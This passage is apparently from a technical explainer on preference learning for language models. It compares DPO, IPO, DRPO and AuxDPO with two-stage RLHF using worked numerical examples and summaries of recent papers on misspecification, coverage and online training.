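The last step replaces the unknown π\* with the policy being trained. With w for the preferred response and l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is minus the log-likelihood of the labels:

−Σᵢ log σ( β log( π(wᵢ|xᵢ) / π_ref(wᵢ|xᵢ) ) − β log( π(lᵢ|xᵢ) / π_ref(lᵢ|xᵢ) ) )

The two terms inside σ are the implicit rewards of w and l. For the optimal policy in the bread example with β = 0.2, the implicit rewards of A and B are 0.135 and −0.665. These are the original rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, each reduced by β log Z = 1.065, so their difference is still 0.8. DPO fixes the arbitrary shift for each prompt by requiring the policy's probabilities to sum to one.

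For one comparison, a gradient step changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

β · σ( r̂(x, l) − r̂(x, w) ) · [ ∇ log π(w|x) − ∇ log π(l|x) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The step raises the probability of w relative to l, and it is largest when the implicit rewards put the two in the wrong order. The middle factor is one minus the predicted probability of the label, as in the gradient of a reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this factor, the language model could degenerate.

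### A family of objectives

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, place DPO in a larger family called Ψ-preference optimisation, or Ψ-PO. Its objective is

E over y ∼ π, y′ ∼ μ of [ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′ | x) ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here μ is the policy that generated the responses for comparison, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The optimal policy has the same form as π\*, with the reward replaced by the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′ | x)) over responses y′ from μ.

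If Ψ is the log odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the BTL model holds, then Ψ(P(y ≻ y′ | x)) is the difference in reward between y and y′. Averaging over y′ leaves r(x, y) minus a term that does not depend on y, so the optimal policy is the same as for two-stage RLHF and DPO.

The log odds give great weight to near-unanimous preferences. Raising a win rate from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41 to the log odds, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.31. At 100 per cent the log odds are infinite, and the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of β.

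Unanimous labels are common because most pairs have only one label. Even with three labels, a response that 80 per cent of people prefer will win all three about half the time. The DPO loss for a unanimous pair keeps falling as the policy's log ratio of w to l grows, just as the likelihood kept rising with the reward of an unbeaten response. With β = 0.1, a predicted probability of 99 per cent requires the policy's odds of w against l to be about 10²⁰ times those of the reference policy.

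A reward model trained on the same labels also has no finite best fit. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise reward models, which keeps the rewards finite and the policy closer to the reference. If the rewards of two responses differ by 3, a policy trained with β = 1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response over the other by at most about 20. DPO loses this protection, though stopping training early can replace some of it.

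### IPO and its price

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from the same paper, sets Ψ(q) = q, so the policy maximises its win rate against μ minus the KL penalty. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the optimal policy can change the log odds between two responses by at most 1/β. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also contrasts IPO with DPO, whose unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL term.

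IPO also has a loss that uses only the comparisons. Let h be the change in the log odds of w against l from the reference policy to the current one:

h = log( π(w|x) / π(l|x) ) − log( π_ref(w|x) / π_ref(l|x) )

The IPO loss for a comparison is (h − 1/(2β))², so it rises again when h exceeds 1/(2β). A single label gives little information about either response's win rate against μ. But both responses are drawn from μ, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that minimising the average loss over such pairs recovers the optimal policy.

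Suppose μ gives only two responses, A and B, equally often. With β = 0.1, the two methods have the following targets for the change in the log odds of A against B.

| Share of labels for A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

The same β sets different penalty strengths in the two columns, because DPO weighs the penalty against reward and IPO weighs it against a probability. The IPO target barely changes as the preference probability rises from 99 to 100 per cent.

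A bounded target can be too small to reverse the reference policy's preference. If the reference policy is 1,100 times as likely to give l as w, its log odds for w are −7. Reaching the IPO target of 5 raises them to −2, which leaves l about seven times as likely as w even though the training loss is zero. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general result. A smaller β gives a larger margin but also weakens the penalty for every other pair.

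IPO also compresses differences between good responses. If nearly all responses from μ have a reward of 0, a response with a reward of 3 beats them 95.3 per cent of the time and one with a reward of 6 beats them 99.8 per cent of the time. The win rates differ by only 0.045, so with β = 0.1 the optimal policy raises the odds of the better response against the other by a factor of 1.6.

With stronger opponents the gap would be wider, so the result depends on which responses the developer samples. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the IPO optimum that separates the effects of the sampling policy and the reference policy. If preferences form a cycle, sampling can even change which response ranks first. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the response with the highest win rate is A if μ mostly gives B, and B if μ mostly gives C.

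### Two chances of being right

A policy's win rate against the reference policy can also be estimated without the BTL model. In 2025, Xu, Ye and colleagues proposed doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), which uses a standard idea from causal inference to combine two imperfect estimates of the win rate so that each can correct the other.

One way to estimate how often people would prefer the new policy's responses is to fit a preference model g(y, y′), which predicts how often people prefer y to y′, and average its predictions over responses from that policy. This fails if g is wrong. The other way is to reweight the observed labels by π/π_ref, the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the data. That ratio will be wrong if the developer has the wrong probabilities for π_ref, as can easily happen with a public dataset.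 Rafailov and colleagues, for example, used dialogue data from an unknown language model and had to fit a substitute reference policy to the preferred responses.

For a comparison of y₁ with y₂, let Z be 1 if the annotator prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise. The doubly robust estimate averages the following over the comparisons:

E over y ∼ π of [ g(y, y₂) ] + ( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) · ( Z − g(y₁, y₂) )

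The method also swaps the roles of y₁ and y₂ and averages the two versions. If g is correct, the errors Z − g average to zero for every pair, so the weights don't matter. If the reference probabilities are correct, the weighted errors measure exactly how far the first term is off.

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often, people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time, and the new policy always gives A. The new policy's true win rate against the reference policy is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

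| Predicted preference for A | Assumed π_ref(A) | First term | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (right) | 0.25 (wrong) | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 60% (wrong) | 0.50 (right) | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 60% (wrong) | 0.25 (wrong) | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

If both are wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of the two mistakes, so it is small when both mistakes are small. For instance, a weight only 10 per cent too high in the last row would give an estimate of 0.66.

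DRPO then maximises the estimated win rate minus a KL penalty. Unlike DPO, it requires the developer to fit a preference model first and to sample from the policy during training. The weights can also vary enormously for long responses, which makes the estimate noisy. Double robustness is a property of the win-rate estimate, so it doesn't guarantee that the language model can represent the best policy.

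### DPO as a weighted projection

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines the assumption that the policy class contains every distribution. A language model can represent only the implicit rewards of policies that its parameters can produce, which are usually a small subset of all possible rewards.

Gopalan and colleagues assume that the labels follow the BTL model with a true reward r and that the developer has unlimited data. They prove that DPO then chooses the available implicit reward r̂ that minimises

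Σ n(x, a, b) · KL( p(x, a, b) ‖ p̂(x, a, b) )

where n counts how often annotators compare a with b, and p and p̂ are the probabilities of preferring a under r and r̂. The sum runs over all prompts and pairs. The result holds because the expected loss for each pair is this divergence plus the entropy of the label, which the policy can't change.

Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of available rewards. If the true reward is in the set, up to a shift for each prompt, the divergence can be zero for every pair and DPO recovers the optimal policy. Otherwise, DPO cannot fit every pair exactly, and the counts n determine which pairs it fits best. More data with the same mix of pairs would give the same fit.

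This misspecification differs from a failure of the BTL model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse preferences that no reward can represent. They detect these by taking three responses, A, B and C, and adding the log odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Under BTL the sum is always zero, which is Luce's product rule in logarithms. They prove that a larger network can bring the fit as close as desired to the best possible score but can't remove the error from a non-zero sum. In Gopalan and colleagues' setting the sum is zero, and a more flexible policy would solve the problem.

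### Three responses and one parameter

In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, three responses to one prompt have true rewards of (1, 2, 0). The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

(exp θ, exp(−θ), 1)

The reference policy has θ = 0. It produces each of the three responses with probability 1/3, and its expected reward is 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. No value of θ can make both of them more likely than the third response.

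The implicit reward of the first response minus that of the third is βθ. Suppose β = 10 and annotators compare only these two responses. The true difference in reward is 1, so DPO sets 10θ = 1, which gives θ = 0.1. This fits the comparisons perfectly, but the policy now gives the best response 30.1 per cent of the time instead of 33.3, and the expected reward falls to 0.968.

Optimising the true reward moves θ in the opposite direction. The optimum is approximately −1/(2β) for large β, which is −0.05 here and raises the expected reward to 1.017. The table shows how DPO's result depends on the comparisons.

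| Pairs compared | θ | Expected reward | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First and third | 0.1 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| Second and third | −0.2 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| First and second | −0.05 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.043 | 1.014 | 1.008 |

Comparing only the second and third responses gives the highest expected reward, but the policy moves so far from the reference that it scores worse than the reference on the penalised objective. Comparing the first and second works well because small changes in θ mainly move probability between those two.

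Neither sampling noise nor label errors can explain the failure, because the calculation uses exact preference probabilities from the BTL model with the true reward. The failure also doesn't depend on leaving the second response out of the comparisons, which would prevent any method from learning its reward. Gopalan and colleagues only require comparisons of the first and third responses to be much more common than the others. If 98 per cent of the comparisons are between those two and 1 per cent are on each of the other pairs, DPO still gives θ = 0.091 and an expected reward of 0.971. With unlimited data, a reward model with a separate score for each response would recover all three rewards from the same comparisons, and optimising the policy against them would give θ close to −0.05.

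The example is extreme because it has only one parameter. Gopalan and colleagues also rely on approximations that are accurate when β is large and the policy stays near the reference. The example proves that DPO can lower the expected reward under ideal conditions, but it doesn't show how much reward real language models lose this way.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, based on the fact that many different rewards lead a restricted policy to the same optimum. In the example, the best θ depends approximately only on the first reward minus the second. The rewards (1, 2, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which differ by (1.5, 1.5, 0), therefore give the same policy, and DPO can express the latter with θ = −0.05.

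AuxDPO gives every response an extra variable δ, which it adds to the implicit reward. The δ values may take up only the part of the true reward that doesn't affect the best policy. In symbols, they must satisfy

E over x ∼ ρ, y ∼ π_ref of [ δ(x, y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0

In the example, this condition makes the first two values of δ equal. Only differences between the values matter, so we can set the third to zero and write a for the other two. Comparing the first response with the third then gives 10θ + a = 1, and comparing the second with the third gives −10θ + a = 2. The solution is a = 1.5 and θ = −0.05, regardless of how the developer divides the comparisons between the two pairs.

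If annotators compare only the first and third responses, the comparisons give one equation for two unknowns, and any θ can fit. So although AuxDPO corrects for a restricted policy class, it can't replace missing comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues prove that if β is large enough and the labels follow the BTL model, the policy that minimises AuxDPO's loss is close to the optimal policy.

With real data, AuxDPO has two extra variables per comparison, one for each response. For large models, checking the condition over the whole dataset takes too much computation, so the implementation adds a penalty for violating it within each batch. The implementation also keeps δ from shrinking to zero, because δ = 0 always satisfies the condition and turns the method back into DPO. The proof doesn't cover this approximate version.

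### Experiments with AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small by current standards. They compared it with DPO, IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant meant to stop preferred responses from losing probability. In one setting, they trained on 80 per cent of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other, they trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and tested on the benchmarks.

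The main accuracy measure is how often the model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. Training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 14 per cent with DPO and by 32 per cent with AuxDPO. For Qwen3 0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8 per cent, while AuxDPO raised it by 18 per cent. AuxDPO did best in nearly every comparison, though IPO beat it once, with Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

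This kind of accuracy is weak evidence about the answers a model will write. Wills and colleagues discuss a similar measure, which compares the policy with the reference, and point out that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction. The lost probability then goes to other responses, which may be worse than either.

A second test avoids this problem by checking the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated for MMLU-Pro. The base model answered 25.4 per cent of the questions correctly.

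| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO leads DPO by 12 points after training on UltraFeedback and by 5 points after training on MMLU-Pro itself. These gains are substantial, but they were measured on questions with known answers. For training on MMLU-Pro, the researchers made preference pairs from the answer key, with the correct option preferred and a wrong one rejected. The results don't show whether people would prefer AuxDPO's responses over DPO's on open-ended requests.

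The researchers also restricted how much of each model could change during training. If DPO's errors come from a limited policy class, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters are trainable. Consistent with this, they report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights. But AuxDPO also did better when every parameter was trainable. Either the policy class is still too limited in that case, or the extra variables help in some other way, for instance by absorbing noisy labels that DPO would fit by changing the policy.

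## When two-stage RLHF and direct optimisation give different results

In the example with three responses and one parameter, DPO failed because the policy was too restricted, and two-stage RLHF with a flexible reward model would have avoided the mistake. With a flexible policy and a limited reward model, DPO does better. The better method therefore depends on what each model can represent and, with real data, on how many comparisons the developer has and which responses they cover.

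### Why the two methods should agree

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that two-stage RLHF and DPO return the same policy under certain conditions. The most important condition is that the reward model can represent all the implicit rewards that the policy can express, and no others. Both methods must also optimise their objectives exactly.

When two-stage RLHF and DPO maximise the same likelihood over the same set of reward functions, they find the same best fit, r̂. Since r̂ is in the set, it is the implicit reward of some policy π̂, which DPO returns. The formula from which DPO is derived shows that π̂ is also the best policy under r̂, so two-stage RLHF returns it too.

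The result holds for any number of comparisons, regardless of which responses they cover. Swamy and colleagues' version with a reference policy assumes that the policy class contains the best-fitting policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods still agree when the reward and policy classes match but contain neither the true reward nor the optimal policy.

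The agreement is puzzling because two-stage training often does better in practice. The data processing inequality from information theory implies that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels used to fit it, and that drawing new responses and scoring them with that model adds none. Yet Swamy and colleagues cite several academic and industry comparisons in which online methods, which train on responses from the current policy, beat offline methods such as standard DPO, which train on a fixed preference dataset.

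### Four combinations of model classes

Shi and colleagues worked out whether two-stage RLHF or direct optimisation does better with unlimited comparisons when the reward and policy classes need not match. They score each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

Their main example again has three responses, A, B and C, and a reference policy that gives each a third of the time. A and B have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The restricted policy class from the previous section has probabilities proportional to (exp θ, exp(−θ), 1), but θ must now lie between −2 and 2. The restricted reward model must give C the average of A's and B's rewards. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the scores are as follows.

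| Policy class | Reward class | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The reference policy scores 8.0, so a method with that score has learned nothing useful.

**When both classes are adequate**, two-stage RLHF and direct optimisation both find the optimal policy. Online DPO, which collects fresh preferences on responses from the current policy, has the same optimum but can approach it more directly. With the PILAF sampler described earlier, online DPO's training steps approximately follow the gradient of the true objective. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the current fit is poor.

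**When only the policy class is too small**, two-stage RLHF is never worse than DPO. In the example, comparisons of A with C push θ up, comparisons of B with C push it down by the same amount, and comparisons of A with B pull it towards zero. DPO therefore leaves θ at zero. Policy optimisation with the true reward moves θ away from zero, because a move in either direction makes C less likely. At θ = 2 the policy gives C 12 per cent of the time instead of 33, which outweighs the loss of nearly all of B's probability. Online DPO with the PILAF sampler also stays at zero, so fresh preferences don't solve the problem.

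When only the reward class is too small, DPO never does worse than two-stage RLHF. For example, if the restricted reward model can't score responses A and B both above C, its best fit may give all three the same reward. Policy optimisation then returns the reference policy, while DPO, which doesn't use this reward model, recovers the optimal policy from the comparisons.

**When both classes are too small**, two-stage RLHF and offline DPO still agree if the classes match, but online DPO can beat both. If A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, two-stage RLHF and offline DPO end at θ = 0.76 and score 15.6. Under online DPO, the policy gives A more often as θ rises, so comparisons of B with C, which push θ down, become rare. Online DPO then ends at θ = 2 and scores 20.3. This advantage comes from the fresh preferences, so a reward model refitted on the same comparisons should benefit too.

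If the reward and policy classes are both too small and don't match, either method can produce the better policy. Shi and colleagues prove this with constructed examples, some of them quite artificial. In one, the reward class contains a single, wrong reward function, which happens to lead to a better policy than DPO's. In another, two-stage RLHF earns about five millionths of a unit less reward than DPO. The examples show that no general ranking exists, but not how large the gap is in real language models.

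In practice, reward models are often smaller than policies. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion. The policy class may still be the one that is too small, because the optimal policy can be a much more complicated function than the reward. A model large enough to judge responses may therefore be too small to produce them.

### What a token-by-token policy has to learn

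A reward model scores finished responses. A language model has to choose each token before it knows how the response will end, so its probabilities must reflect the rewards of possible endings. For a partial response y₁…yₜ, Shi and colleagues define a value q, which works out as

q(y₁…yₜ) = β log E over completions from π_ref of [ exp(r/β) ]

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by exp(q/β) and rescales.

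Suppose β = 1 and an answer can open in two ways. After the first opening, the reference policy produces endings with rewards of 2 and 0 equally often. After the second, the reward is always 1. The average reward is 1 in both cases, but q is 1.43 for the first opening and 1 for the second. The optimal policy therefore raises the odds of the first opening by a factor of exp(0.43) = 1.54. If the reference policy produced the ending with reward 2 more often, q for the first opening would rise even though each response's reward stayed the same. DPO has to learn q, which depends on both the reward and the reference policy, while a reward model only has to learn the reward.

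This matters for the number of labels needed if the reward is sparse, meaning that only k of the d features affect it. Shi and colleagues cite work in which good reward models used between 4.2 and 7.5 per cent of the fixed features. The values of partial responses need not be sparse, because a feature that doesn't affect the reward directly may still help predict how the response will end.

Shi and colleagues prove the resulting gap for two-token responses. They measure error as the squared difference between estimated and true reward differences, averaged over the training comparisons. An ℓ0-constrained estimator finds the best fit with at most k non-zero coefficients, while an ℓ1-regularised estimator penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The last column uses d = 1,000, k = 50 and n = 10,000 comparisons, and omits constants.

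| Estimator | Order of the error bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ℓ0-constrained | k log d / n | 0.035 |
| Reward model, ℓ1-regularised | √(k log d / n) | 0.19 |
| DPO, maximum likelihood | d / n | 0.10 |

The ℓ0 estimator has about a third of DPO's error, but finding the best 50 of 1,000 features by exhaustive search requires checking about 10⁸⁵ sets. The ℓ1 estimator is practical to compute, but its guarantee here is worse than DPO's. A reward model fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood doesn't use sparsity, so its bound is d/n, the same as DPO's. The theorem therefore explains an advantage of ordinary two-stage RLHF only if neural network training favours sparse or otherwise simple rewards without an explicit penalty.

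The proof that no estimator can beat d/n for DPO requires n to be at least of order d² log d, which is about 7 million in the example. With 10,000 comparisons, 0.10 is therefore only an upper bound. Even with 7 million, only the ℓ0 estimator has a proven advantage, because the ℓ1 bound is about 50 times DPO's. Either DPO or the ℓ0 method could still have the smaller final policy loss at that sample size, since DPO's loss is at least of order 0.14 and the loss with the ℓ0 reward model is at most of order 0.22.

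The construction is also special in that the second token repeats the first in every training response, the estimators are given the correct coefficients for the second token, and the features are chosen so that the values are not sparse. Shi and colleagues say the theorems don't extend directly to longer responses, though they expect the same problem there.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods for linear rewards and log-linear policies, measuring the loss in reward without the KL penalty. According to Shi and colleagues, the loss from sampling error is of order √(d/n) for two-stage RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO. With d = 1,000, n = 10,000 and β = 0.1, that gives 0.32 for RLHF and 1 for DPO. DPO's error shrinks faster as n grows and is smaller beyond about 100,000 comparisons. If the reward class doesn't contain the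 true reward, two-stage RLHF also loses reward because of the gap between the true reward and the closest one in the class. DPO has a corresponding loss when it can't represent the ideal policy.

Shi and colleagues measure the penalised objective instead, because both methods were designed to maximise it. They also show that a gap can arise even when the reward and the policy have the same number of parameters. In Nika and colleagues' bounds, the advantage of a reward model comes partly from it having fewer parameters than the policy.

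### A controlled test on summaries

Swamy and colleagues tried to reproduce the conditions of their equivalence theorem in an experiment. They trained small Pythia language models to summarise text, using the same optimiser, comparisons and fine-tuned starting model for both methods. The reward model had only one extra linear layer.

Their two-stage method is also called online DPO, but it differs from Shi and colleagues'. The policy generates 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new comparison. Nobody labels the new pairs, so all the information about preferences comes from the original labels.

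Summaries from online training won clearly more often when GPT-4o judged them, although the theory predicts no difference. The gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the number of original comparisons varied. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and by more than a second pass over the original comparisons did. The extra online training improved the penalised likelihood objective too, so the gain did not come only from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences.

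One possible explanation that Swamy and colleagues examined is that training on the current policy's own responses is valuable in itself. They object that the reward model's labels contain no new information, and that with unlimited computation one could find the best policy for a given reward without drawing any samples. The objection is correct, but real training uses limited computation, and correcting the current policy's likely mistakes could still be a better use of it than training on old responses.

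A related explanation is that online training makes the optimisation problem easier. If so, more online samples might help further, even though they add no information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate. This is evidence against a benefit from more samples alone, though not against a benefit from the right kind of responses.

Another possibility is that reward models can make better use of varied data. The original comparisons involved summaries from many policies, so the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned starting model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o provided all the labels. On this dataset, online training from the starting model only matched offline DPO, but a further round starting from the DPO policy still improved the summaries. Online training can therefore help even without a broad mixture of training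 data.

### Coverage and the missing penalty

Offline DPO may also do worse because it controls the distance from the reference policy less reliably. Two-stage RLHF estimates the KL penalty from responses that the current policy generates. The DPO loss contains β but depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B 49.5 per cent of the time each and C 1 per cent, and annotators compare only A with B. The DPO loss depends only on how the policy changes the odds of A against B, so a policy that changes these odds correctly but gives C 99 per cent of the time has the same loss as one that makes the same change and still gives C 1 per cent of the time. The KL divergence of the first policy from the reference policy is about 4.5, so two-stage RLHF would subtract about 4.5β from its score.

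Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need the comparisons to cover more of the possible responses than online RLHF does. Their counterexample is a policy far from the reference whose implicit reward is close to the true reward on the data. Gopalan and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether DPO would ever return that policy. Training that starts at the reference policy may never reach such policies, but a guarantee still has to rule them out.

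Coverage doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. According to Swamy and colleagues, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap with online methods but doesn't close it. They used the same form of regularisation for both methods in their own experiments. In the restricted-policy example, DPO fails even though annotators compare every pair equally often.

### Is judging easier than writing?

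Reward models may also generalise better than implicit rewards. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward, using the same language model and the same comparisons for each: an ordinary reward model with a linear output layer, the policy's log probabilities without a reference policy, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out comparisons, the ordinary reward model was the most accurate and DPO's implicit reward the least.

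Each reward was then used for best-of-N sampling, with summaries from either the fine-tuned model or the DPO policy. As N increased, the three rewards ranked in the same order as they had on held-out comparisons. This test separates the quality of the reward from policy training, because every reward is applied to the same kind of summaries. It is good evidence that ordinary reward models learned more from the same labels, but it doesn't explain why.

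Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is often easier to learn than producing one. Their example is a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple rule from relatively few comparisons, and policy optimisation then computes the turns. Offline DPO has to learn the turns from the comparisons. In effect, two-stage training searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

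A preference for simple rewards is an assumption that the training procedure adds to the data, much as a Bayesian prior does, so the gap doesn't contradict the data processing inequality. If the true reward is simple, the assumption reduces the error. With unlimited labels, the assumption would no longer matter and the gap should disappear.

The researchers looked for evidence that judging summaries is in fact simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost equally good summaries in best-of-N sampling, and a much larger one gave no clear improvement. They also predicted that the advantage of online training would disappear if judging were no easier than writing. They tested this in two ways:

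- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing simpler. Online training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point.
- They replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's words follow those of a reference summary written by a person. A judge then needs to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement.

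Both results fit the explanation, but neither is decisive. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict overlap with a reference summary that wasn't in its input. It may have been inaccurate, in which case training against it probably wouldn't help.

Razin, Lin and colleagues proposed a different cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They found that implicit rewards depend more on superficial features of the wording than ordinary reward models do. An ordinary reward model scores a response from its internal representation of the text, in which paraphrases are likely to be similar. An implicit reward is a sum of log ratios for the tokens in the response, so raising it for one wording may barely raise it for a paraphrase. They found that implicit rewards often generalised worse when the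 wording changed, and argued against the view that the difficulty of generation causes the problem.

If Swamy and colleagues are right, the gap should grow for long tasks that require planning, and a better way of computing the implicit reward wouldn't remove it. If reliance on wording is the main cause, more varied wording in the comparisons might reduce the gap. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments on summaries don't measure how much each contributes.

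### Comparisons with good and weak reward models

Shi and colleagues tested their four cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), comparing two-stage RLHF with online DPO over three runs per setting. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To restrict the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer.

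The results agreed with the theory. RLHF did better with the true reward and a restricted policy, while online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a fully trainable policy. Online DPO also did better when both the reward model and the policy were restricted, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a particularly weak reward model. When both model classes were adequate, multiplying the rewards by a larger factor gave RLHF a clear advantage, as expected from the approximation behind online DPO.

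In a separate experiment, they trained reward models and offline DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, labelled either for overall quality or for safety. The reward models did better than DPO as the number of comparisons fell. Neither method used a sparse estimator, so this supports the idea that ordinary training already favours simple rewards, but it doesn't show that sparsity explains the difference.

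Studies of larger models show a similar dependence on the reward. Shi and colleagues cite Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF with a perfect reward signal beat DPO on safety and programming tasks with Llama models. They also cite Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF could beat DPO on Tulu 2 models when the reward model was good. More recently, Razin and colleagues found that DPO learned the reward less accurately than a separate reward model did in experiments with Gemma 2, Qwen and Llama models. The gap is therefore probably not limited to GPT-2 or Pythia, but even the models in these studies are small compared with the leading ones of 2026.

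In the original DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, however, DPO beat PPO. Shi and colleagues suggest that the reward model was weak, since it was based on GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes. That can't be the whole explanation, because on film reviews DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward. PPO may also have been poorly tuned. Xu and colleagues found that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks once they used large batches, normalised the reward signal and let the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. The result of a comparison between DPO and PPO therefore depends partly on how well the researchers ran PPO.

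### The reward model or the fresh responses?

Most of these comparisons change two things at once. Two-stage RLHF uses a separate reward model and trains on fresh responses from the current policy, while offline DPO does neither. The various forms of online DPO help to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Method | Responses used to train the policy | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
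| Offline DPO | Fixed dataset | Original labels |
| Online DPO in Swamy and colleagues | Current or recent policy | Reward model fitted to the original labels |
| Online DPO in Shi and colleagues | Current policy | New labels from the true reward |
| Two-stage RLHF | Current policy | Reward model fitted to the original labels |

The experiment with the narrower dataset comes closest to isolating the effect of the reward model. Offline DPO and the first round of online training both used summaries from the same starting model, but offline DPO used GPT-4o's labels and the online round used the reward model's. They performed about equally well, so replacing the original labels with a reward model's scores brings no clear benefit when the responses come from the same policy.

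The gain came from training on new responses. Once DPO had changed the policy, its summaries differed from those in the dataset and had no labels. The reward model could score them, so training could continue without more labelling. A reward model is most useful for responses like these, which the original labels don't cover and which can't be used for training without some source of preferences.

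Swamy and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward could pick out better summaries from those the DPO policy generated, so a separate reward model isn't strictly necessary for this. The separate model did rank the summaries more accurately, and its benefit is therefore mainly that it makes fewer mistakes on new responses. Those mistakes grow as the policy moves further from the data, and over-optimisation can turn the gain into a loss.

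New labels on the current policy's responses would correct some of these mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' experiment with weak reward models, online DPO received new preferences from the true reward, while the reward model had learned from an existing dataset, so some of DPO's advantage may have come from better labels. To measure the effect of the reward model alone, researchers would have to refit it on the same comparisons that online DPO receives.
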